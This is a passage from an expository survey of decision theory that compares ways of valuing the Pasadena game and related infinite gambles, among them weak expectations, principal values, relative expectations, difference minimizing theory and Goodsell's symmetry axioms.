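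The theorem establishes less than Easwaran wanted. It applies to the average of many plays, which is what someone would receive by playing n times with every payoff divided by n. Sprenger and Heesen note that it does not extend to the total, which is what someone would receive by playing n times at full stakes. It also does not settle the price of a single play. Two people with different attitudes to very large gains and losses can rationally disagree about the price of one Pasadena game, which Sprenger and Heesen consider reasonable.

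It also changes the original problem, in which each dollar adds one unit of utility without limit. Sprenger and Heesen defend the change by arguing that unlimited utility may not allow a consistent account of rational choice in such games. They add that limited utility is psychologically realistic. With unlimited utility, they argue, a person would have to give up a long and happy life for a gamble that offers a tiny chance of something even better and otherwise takes away everything they value. Readers who agree with Hájek and Nover that unlimited utility belongs in the theory will find the theorem correct but irrelevant to the original problem.

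### Games without a weak expectation

Even if fully defended, the rule would not cover every game. Bartha (2016) proved in *Making Do Without Expectations* that some games like Pasadena have no weak expectation, and developed a theory of relative utilities for comparing them.

Such a game is easy to build from the two conditions, though Bartha's own example may differ. Suppose a random device picks a whole number n with probability 1/(n(n + 1)), so that 1 has a probability of 1/2, 2 a probability of 1/6 and 3 a probability of 1/12. The player wins n + 1 dollars if n is odd and pays n + 1 dollars if it is even. The weighted payoffs are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on, as in the Pasadena game. But the probability of a win or loss larger than x dollars is 1/x when x is a whole number above 1, so the tail condition fails. In a million plays, the chance of at least one win or loss above a million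 dollars is about 63 per cent, and the chance is about the same for a billion plays and a billion dollars. The average payoff never becomes likely to be near any number. Anyone who thinks that the series itself makes ln 2 the right value for Pasadena should presumably say the same about this game, but Pasadena has a weak expectation and this game does not.

Vallentyne and Lauwers describe a game that has no weak expectation even though it meets the tail condition. It meets the condition because its payoffs are the same size as Pasadena's, but they choose the signs so that the cut-off expectations swing between 0 and 1 forever. They suggest that such a game is worth at least 0 and at most 1, but has no exact value within that range.

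In 2014, Jeremy Gwiazda proposed a rule that gives an answer in more cases. It adds the weighted payoffs in order of increasing payoff size and does not involve repeated plays, so it assigns ln 2 both to Pasadena and to the game with the random device. In *Principal Values and Weak Expectations* (2014), Easwaran showed that Gwiazda's rule gives no answer for many games that have an ordinary expectation. This can happen because the sum never reaches some of the payoffs. Suppose a game pays $2 with probability 1/2, and otherwise pays 50 cents, 75 cents, 87.5 cents and so on, always less than a dollar, with probabilities 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Its expectation is about $1.33, but the sum never reaches the $2 prize because infinitely many smaller payoffs come before it.

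Easwaran's remedy was to use the cut-off condition without the tail condition. He removed all gains and losses above some size, took the expectation of the rest, and let the cut-off grow without bound. Mathematicians call the result a principal value, after a method that Augustin-Louis Cauchy used for integrals. Whenever the ordinary or weak expectation is finite, the principal value exists and equals it. According to Meacham, in *Difference Minimizing Theory*, the principal value also gives the desired verdict in the game that Bartha used to argue against weak expectations.

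Principal values have a defect of their own. Meacham reports that Easwaran noticed that adding the same amount to every payoff can leave a game with no principal value. An example is a symmetric version of the St Petersburg game, which Vallentyne and Lauwers use for a different purpose. It pays or costs $4 with probability 1/4 each, $8 with probability 1/8 each, and so on. Every gain cancels a loss of the same size, so the principal value is zero. If every payoff rises by a dollar, the gains become $5, $9, $17 and so on, while the losses become $3, $7, $15 and so on. As the cut-off rises, it now takes in each loss before the matching gain, so the expectation of the payoffs within it keeps swinging between about 0 and about 1. The improved game should be worth a dollar more, but it has no principal value. Meacham therefore uses an amended version, the stable principal value.

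The repair also loses the original motivation, Easwaran's argument about ending up behind, because a player's average payoff need not be close to the principal value, however many times they play. The remaining motivation is the even treatment of gains and losses, which Sprenger and Heesen had already criticised.

### Selling a ticket and buying it back

In *How to co-exist with nonexistent expectations*, McCutcheon (2018) objects to valuing a game with an undefined expectation by any rule, because anyone who does so is open to a diachronic Dutch book, a series of trades at different times that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss.

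For the Pasadena game, such a trap could work as follows (McCutcheon's version may differ). We sort the possible outcomes into groups. The first group contains only heads on toss 1, which pays $2. The second contains the outcomes where the first heads comes on toss 2 or on any odd-numbered toss from 3 to 29. Given that the outcome is in this group, the expected payoff is about $2.01. Each later group contains one loss and enough gains to bring its expected payoff to at least $2. There are always enough gains left to do this, because they add up to infinity.

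A person who values the game at ln 2 owns a ticket and gladly sells it for 70 cents. Someone then tosses the coin and announces only which group the outcome belongs to. Whichever group it is, the ticket now has an ordinary expectation of at least $2, so the person buys it back for $1.90. They end up with the ticket they started with and $1.20 less.

Groups with a higher expected payoff would trap someone who valued the game at $5 or $100, so the trap does not count against ln 2 in particular. As in Lin's wasted journey, the person loses because they will value a ticket more highly whatever they learn. Goodsell gives up the principle that rules out such preferences, and could accept this possible loss as a consequence of allowing unlimited payoffs. McCutcheon prefers to leave such games without a value and compare them only with one another.

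## Axioms that compare games without an expected value

Altadena is clearly better than Pasadena, even if we don't know what either game is worth. Mark Colyvan's *Relative Expectation Theory* (2008) builds a theory on such comparisons. It appeared the same year that Hájek and Nover used Fine's result to call for new axioms. Later authors extended the theory to more games, and Goodsell has since derived its central principle from axioms about symmetry.

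### Comparing games toss by toss

Colyvan's method subtracts the second game's payoff from the first's for each possible outcome of the coin tosses, multiplies each difference by its probability and adds the results. The total is the relative expectation of the first game over the second. Altadena always pays a dollar more than Pasadena, so the weighted differences are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1 in any order. Altadena is therefore better by one dollar, although neither game has an expectation.

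If both games have finite expectations, the relative expectation is the difference between those expectations. If Altadena paid a dollar less than Pasadena on the hundredth toss alone, it would no longer dominate Pasadena, but its relative expectation would still be positive, at 1 − 2/2¹⁰⁰. However, the method cannot determine whether Pasadena is better than nothing, because the differences are then Pasadena's own payoffs, which have no expected value.

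The result also depends on how one matches the outcomes of the two games. Suppose separate coins decide Altadena and Pasadena, which leaves the odds within each game unchanged. If Pasadena's coin lands heads on the first toss, Pasadena pays $2, but Altadena's coin could still first land heads on any toss. The differences in those cases alone include infinite total gains and infinite total losses, so the relative expectation is undefined.

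Colyvan and Hájek (2016) assessed the theory's strengths and limits in *Making Ado Without Expectations*. According to Meacham, they suggested matching outcomes with the same probability, which would pair the third toss of one coin with the third toss of the other and restore the answer of one dollar. Meacham objects that we don't have to match outcomes this way, and that a slight bias in one coin would make it impossible.

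The matching affects whether the relative expectation of two games is finite, but all matchings that give a finite answer give the same one. If we cap the gains and losses of both games at some size, each capped game has an ordinary expectation, and the difference between the two expectations doesn't depend on the matching. As the cap rises, this difference converges to the relative expectation whenever that is finite.

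Meacham also describes a simple case that the method cannot handle. You can bet either $2 or $1, at even odds, that a friend's coin toss will land tails. If you bet $2, the friend will use a coin that lands tails two-thirds of the time. If you bet $1, the friend will use a fair coin. The $2 bet has an expectation of about 67 cents, and the $1 bet has an expectation of zero. But Colyvan's formula requires a single probability for tails, and here that probability depends on which bet you choose.

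Bartha proposed relative utilities as another way to compare games that have no expected value. Russell and Isaacs illustrate this kind of comparison with a choice between staying at home, going to the park and going to the aquarium. Relative to staying at home, the aquarium is twice as good as the park if a half chance of the aquarium, and home otherwise, is exactly as good as the park for sure. Such ratios can describe a person's preferences among games without expectations, but only once those preferences are given. Meacham points out that Bartha's theory yields no recommendations without further assumptions about the preferences. Hájek and Nover wanted new axioms to constrain them.

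Colyvan and Hájek concluded that relative expectations and relative utilities each make progress on the problem cases, but neither solves them all. McCutcheon later amended their version of relative expectation theory to make it a more workable extension of expected utility theory.

### Combining relative and weak expectations

Vallentyne and Lauwers also take the differences between two games toss by toss, but they use the weak expectation of the differences. In one of their examples, a game pays the St Petersburg and Pasadena payoffs together. Its difference from St Petersburg is the Pasadena game, whose weak expectation is ln 2, so the combined game is ln 2 better than St Petersburg. Although both games are infinitely valuable, a player should be willing to pay up to about 69 cents to exchange St Petersburg for the combined game.

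The same rule gives Pasadena a value of ln 2 relative to a game that always pays nothing. It also ranks Altadena a dollar above Pasadena when the two games use different coins, because the average difference over many plays is very likely to be close to a dollar. If the average difference stays within a range without approaching a single number, Vallentyne and Lauwers use the range, as they do for single games.

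Vallentyne and Lauwers tentatively suggest that no other comparisons are sound. If they are right, two St Petersburg tickets on different coins are not equally good, but neither is better, because the average difference between them never becomes predictable. Adding a million dollars to one ticket would not make them comparable. Vallentyne and Lauwers accept that two games with identical odds need not have equal value.

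### Lining up the payoffs by size

Meacham rejects that conclusion. He argues that for someone who cares only about money, only the possible payoffs and their probabilities should matter. His difference minimizing theory therefore does not depend on which tosses produce which payoffs. It arranges each game's payoffs along a line from lowest to highest, gives each a width equal to its probability, and compares the two games at every point.

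For a St Petersburg ticket, the first half of the line is at $2, the next quarter at $4, the next eighth at $8 and so on. If a second ticket pays a dollar more, its line is a dollar higher everywhere, whether it uses the same coin or a different one, so it is better by one dollar. Two games with the same odds of each payoff have identical lines and are equally choiceworthy. If one game stochastically dominates another, its line is never lower and is higher somewhere, so it is better.

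When the differences between the lines have no ordinary total, Meacham uses Easwaran's stable principal value, which makes the Pasadena game worth ln 2 more than nothing. Easwaran was agnostic about principal values because he had no principled argument for them, and Meacham lets sceptics omit this step.

The theory's oddest result concerns double or nothing. If the owner of a St Petersburg ticket agrees to double or nothing on one more fair toss, the chances of winning $4, $8, $16 and so on stay the same, but the 1/2 chance of winning $2 becomes a 1/2 chance of winning nothing. Under the theory, this apparently fair bet makes the ticket a dollar worse. So does a bet that doubles the payoff if the same toss lands the other way. Yet the average of the two altered tickets' payoffs always equals the original payoff, so the theory implies that the average of two gambles can be better than either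 one.

Meacham accepts this and blames the assumption that double or nothing is always fair. Someone who starts with a sure dollar and keeps accepting double or nothing forever ends up with nothing, so anyone who wants to keep the assumption must restrict it too.

### Shifting, stretching and negating the payoffs

None of these theories values the alternating St Petersburg game. Goodsell reaches it in *Symmetries of Value* from more general axioms. A person can compare any two games and satisfies independence, ranks games with finitely many payoffs by their expectations, and respects stochastic dominance, which replaces the usual continuity axiom. Goodsell then adds two principles about symmetry:

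- A ranking of two games stays the same if we add the same amount to every payoff in both games, or multiply every payoff by the same positive number.
- The ranking reverses if we multiply every payoff in both games by −1.

The symmetry principles differ from the fact that utility has no natural zero or unit. Changing the zero or unit only changes the numbers assigned to the same outcomes, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Doubling every prize produces a different game, and the other axioms do not require a ranking of games to stay the same when all their prizes are doubled. Goodsell proves that those axioms neither imply the symmetry principles nor contradict them. The argument for adding the principles is that a ranking that violated them would depend on something besides probabilities and the relative spacing of the outcomes, and it is hard to say what that could be.

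One immediate result is that a game whose gains and losses mirror each other, such as the symmetric St Petersburg game, is exactly as good as nothing. If it were better than nothing, its negated version would be worse than nothing. But the two versions offer the same payoffs with the same odds, so they must be equally good.

The alternating game needs one more step. With probability one half, the first toss is heads and the payoff is −2. Otherwise, the player faces the same game with every payoff multiplied by −2. If the game has a value v, then

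v = ½ × (−2) + ½ × (−2v) = −1 − v,

so v is −1/2. This is also the midpoint of the running total's swings between −1 and 0.

This short version assumes that the game has a value, and that multiplying the payoffs by −2 multiplies the value by −2. Goodsell's proof assumes neither. Suppose the game is better than a sure loss of 50 cents. Multiplying the payoffs by −2 reverses the ranking, so the multiplied game is worse than a sure gain of $1. An even chance of −$2 or the multiplied game is then worse than an even chance of −$2 or $1, which is worth −50 cents. The first of these gambles is the original game, so the original game is worse than a sure loss of 50 cents, which contradicts the supposition. Supposing that the game is worse than a sure loss of 50 cents leads to a similar contradiction. Since any two games are comparable, the game must be as good as a sure loss of 50 cents.

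### The route to ln 2

Goodsell also derives from the symmetry principles that Altadena is a dollar better than Pasadena. The derivation covers any two games whose difference in payoffs takes only finitely many values. Extending it to all of Colyvan's relative expectations requires a further continuity axiom. Under this axiom, if every game in a sequence is at least as good as some game Y, and the expected size of the difference in payoffs between those games and a final game shrinks to zero, then the final game is also at least as good as Y. Goodsell's version allows any matching of outcomes, so it also works for games played with different coins.

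To value Pasadena, Goodsell compares it with a game called Highland Park, which has the same gains but larger losses. Highland Park's payoffs are 2, −4, 8/3, −16/3 and so on. Weighted by probability, they are 1, −1, 1/3, −1/3 and so on. The weighted differences between Pasadena and Highland Park are 0, 1 − 1/2, 0, 1/3 − 1/4 and so on. None is negative, so they add up to ln 2 in any order, and Pasadena is better by that amount.

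Goodsell still has to show that Highland Park is worth nothing. Cancelling each gain against the next loss would assume a particular order of addition, so the proof uses the game's structure instead. Taken alone, the gains form a game, G, that pays $2 with probability 3/4, $8/3 with probability 3/16 and so on. Highland Park is a two-thirds chance of G and a one-third chance of G with its payoffs multiplied by −2.

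If G had a finite value, the two parts would obviously cancel. But G has an infinite expectation, and doubling the payoffs of such a game while halving the chance of playing it can change how good it is. A St Petersburg ticket, for example, is a dollar better than a half chance of a ticket with doubled payoffs. The proof therefore has to show that G is different:

1. Compare G with a quarter chance of G multiplied by four. The $2 payoff puts G ahead by $1.50, and its smaller later payoffs put it behind by $1.50, so the two are equally good.
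2. G is also exactly as good as a half chance of G doubled. If it were better, the symmetry principles would make the half chance of G doubled better than the quarter chance of G quadrupled, so G would be better than that too, which contradicts step 1. The same reasoning shows that it cannot be worse.
3. We can therefore replace the two-thirds chance of G in Highland Park with a one-third chance of G doubled. What remains is a one-third chance of G doubled, a one-third chance of the same payoffs as losses, and a one-third chance of nothing. Gains and losses now mirror each other, so the game is worth nothing.

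This argument for ln 2 relies on treating gains and losses evenly, as the second symmetry principle requires, but not on repeated plays or a privileged order of adding. The other proposals may share this assumption, so the argument is more a precise statement of it than an independent addition to Hájek's "hexangulation".

The axioms also give a value to Bartha's own example, the Arroyo game, which has no weak expectation. This is the game with the random device, which pays 2, −3, 4, −5 and so on. Goodsell adds 50 cents to every payoff, so the payoffs become 2.5, −2.5, 4.5, −4.5 and so on. Each gain is more likely than the matching loss. Cancelling equal chances of equal gains and losses leaves a 1/3 chance of $2.50, a 1/30 chance of $4.50 and so on. The remaining game has an ordinary expectation of 0.5 + ln 2, so subtracting the 50 cents gives the Arroyo game a value of ln 2.

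The table shows by how much the first option in each comparison is better according to each theory.

| Comparison | Relative expectation | Relative weak expectation | Difference minimizing | Symmetry axioms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altadena and Pasadena, same coin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Altadena and Pasadena, different coins | no answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| St Petersburg plus $1 and St Petersburg, different coins | no answer | incomparable | 1 | 1 |
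| Pasadena and nothing | no answer | ln 2 | ln 2 | ln 2 |
| Arroyo and nothing | no answer | incomparable | ln 2 | ln 2 |
| Alternating St Petersburg and nothing | no answer | incomparable | no answer | −1/2 |

### Must every two games be comparable?

Goodsell's extra answers depend on the assumption that any two games are comparable. Without it, the proof about the alternating game shows only that the game is neither better nor worse than losing 50 cents. Meacham explains that this is weaker than equality, because adding a dollar to one of two equally good options makes it better than the other, while two incomparable options may remain incomparable.

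Goodsell proves that the axioms are consistent by starting with a partial ranking, based on the games' cut-off expectations, and showing that one can always extend it to further pairs of games without violating the axioms. A standard theorem, Zorn's lemma, then guarantees that a complete ranking exists, but it gives no procedure for finding one. Goodsell notes that, because of a result by Lauwers, constructivists cannot accept the demand for a complete ranking together with the other axioms, since they hold that a mathematical object exists only if someone can construct it. The derivations of the values of the Pasadena and alternating games rely on the assumption that every pair of games is ranked, though they don't require anyone to find the complete ranking.

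### Games that no outcome can match

Even a complete ranking does not give every game a price. Under stochastic dominance, the St Petersburg game is better than every payoff it could produce. Russell and Isaacs show that this conflicts with an infinite version of independence, which says that replacing each part of a gamble with something better improves the whole. The St Petersburg game is a mixture of its possible payoffs. If we replace each payoff with a ticket to a new St Petersburg game, every part improves. But the new gamble always yields a St Petersburg ticket, so it is equivalent to the original game, and the game would have to be better than itself.

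Russell and Isaacs prove that, for complete and transitive preferences, the infinite version of independence holds exactly when every gamble can be matched with an outcome of equal value, adding new outcomes if necessary. The infinite version is also equivalent to ordinary independence plus a limit on value that rules out any endless sequence of prospects, each at least twice as good as the one before. This limit allows some outcomes to be infinitely better than others, but the Pasadena game's unlimited payoffs violate it. Anyone who accepts the infinite version must therefore exclude the game rather than value it.

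Russell and Isaacs are not certain this is right. They consider Methuselah, who would give up a dollar for even the smallest chance of a longer life, if the extra life were long enough. His preferences seem reasonable to them, but these preferences permit gambles like St Petersburg. Goodsell and Meacham can cite such cases in favour of unlimited utility, but they must then give up the infinite version of independence.

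### Equal odds and unequal value

The theorem by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane is a problem for any theory that gives games with equal odds equal value. Meacham restates it using differences between games. The ordinary, reversed and delayed versions of St Petersburg have the same odds. If they are equally good, and the difference between two equally good games is always as good as nothing, then ordinary minus delayed and delayed minus reversed are both as good as nothing. These two gambles should then be equally good, so the difference between them should also be as good as nothing. But the first always pays $2 more than the second.

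Vallentyne and Lauwers respond by denying that equal odds guarantee equal value. Meacham keeps that principle but says that neither of the two gambles can be compared with getting nothing, so it doesn't follow that they are equally good. The axioms make any two games comparable, so Goodsell cannot say this and must instead deny that the difference between two equally good games is always as good as getting nothing.

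In the example, the ordinary game's payoff minus the delayed game's is itself a gamble. It pays the delayed game's payoff if the first toss is tails, and $2 minus that payoff if it is heads. These payoffs are symmetric around $1, so by the symmetry principles the gamble is worth exactly $1. Yet adding it to a delayed ticket gives the payoffs of an ordinary ticket, which is no better than the delayed ticket.
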